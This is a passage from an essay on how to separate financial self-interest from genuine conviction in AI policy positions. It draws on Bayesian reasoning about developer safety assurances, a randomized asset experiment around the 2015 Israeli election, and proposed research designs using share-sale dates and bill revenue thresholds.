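We can trust testimony less without believing the opposite. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer would call its model safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who began with even odds should put the chance that the model is safe at 61 per cent after hearing the developer's assurance. If an independent evaluator would pass 95 per cent of safe models but only 10 per cent of unsafe ones, a pass would raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent. The developer's assurance is much weaker evidence than the evaluator's pass, but it still raises the chance that the model is safe.

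A layperson cannot use interest to choose between two experts who both have one, as Sacks and Amodei do. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, which makes agreement among its members weaker evidence than it seems. He thinks a layperson's best evidence may be an expert's track record. Someone who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. Likewise, a legislator who could not judge a 2024 forecast of what AI models would do by 2026 can now check whether it came true and adjust their trust in the forecaster.

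### Designs that could separate the explanations

The best way to check whether people's positions came before their financial stake is to look at what they wrote before they had one. A researcher could collect what several hundred AI scientists and investors wrote about regulation before 2020, then compare how views changed among those who later acquired shares in AI companies and those who did not. If the new shareholders moved towards their companies' positions and the others' views did not change, the shares would be a likely cause. The sample has to include people who never became rich or famous, not only people like Altman, whose old posts are easy to find because of what he did afterwards.

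One can also check whether people's positions change after they sell their assets. Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, tested the effect of acquiring assets in an experiment before the 2015 Israeli election. They gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100 to voters randomly chosen from a group of 1,345 Jewish Israelis, who could trade them for up to seven weeks. Support for parties sceptical of peace talks was 4 to 5 percentage points lower among voters who received assets than the control group's 36 per cent.

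Peace talks tend to raise share prices in the region, so the new investors might have voted only to increase the value of their assets. To test this, Jha and Shayo also chose at random which investors had to give up their assets before election day and which kept them until afterwards. The effect was at least as strong among those who no longer held the assets, and it still showed in voting intentions a year later. The investors seem to have changed their minds about the economic risks of conflict. This is unusually good evidence for something like Beard's group-experience thesis, in which owning property shapes people's views.

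Researchers cannot give legislators AI shares at random, but some sales happen on dates that have little to do with the owner's opinions. New officials often have to sell when they take office. Anthropic's founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, and a researcher could compare what they ask for before and after the restriction ends. If someone's position changed soon after a sale, money would be a likely reason for the old position. If it stayed the same, the stake might never have mattered, or it might have created a belief that outlasted it, as it did in Israel. The founders are a harder case because they may care about the value of shares they have pledged to give away.

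Researchers can use positions that cost their holders money to tell self-interest from conviction, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. They should estimate the cost before looking up who took which position, because a hidden benefit is easy to find afterwards. It also matters whether a company accepts the cost alone, as Anthropic does with its own 14-day wait, or only if its rivals bear it too, as with the longer wait Anthropic wants Congress to require.

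Companies that differ only in their economic interests are the hardest to find. Even OpenAI and Anthropic differ in several ways, and with only two companies, any of these differences could explain why they disagree. It might work better to compare companies' positions before and after a bill's threshold changes. Suppose one draft applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and the next raises the figure to $500 million. The companies in between are immediately exempt, while their staff, products and beliefs stay the same. If they drop their objections and companies above and below the range don't, they probably objected because of the cost of complying. This comparison would need a few dozen companies of the right size that had commented on both drafts, and most AI bills may have only a handful.
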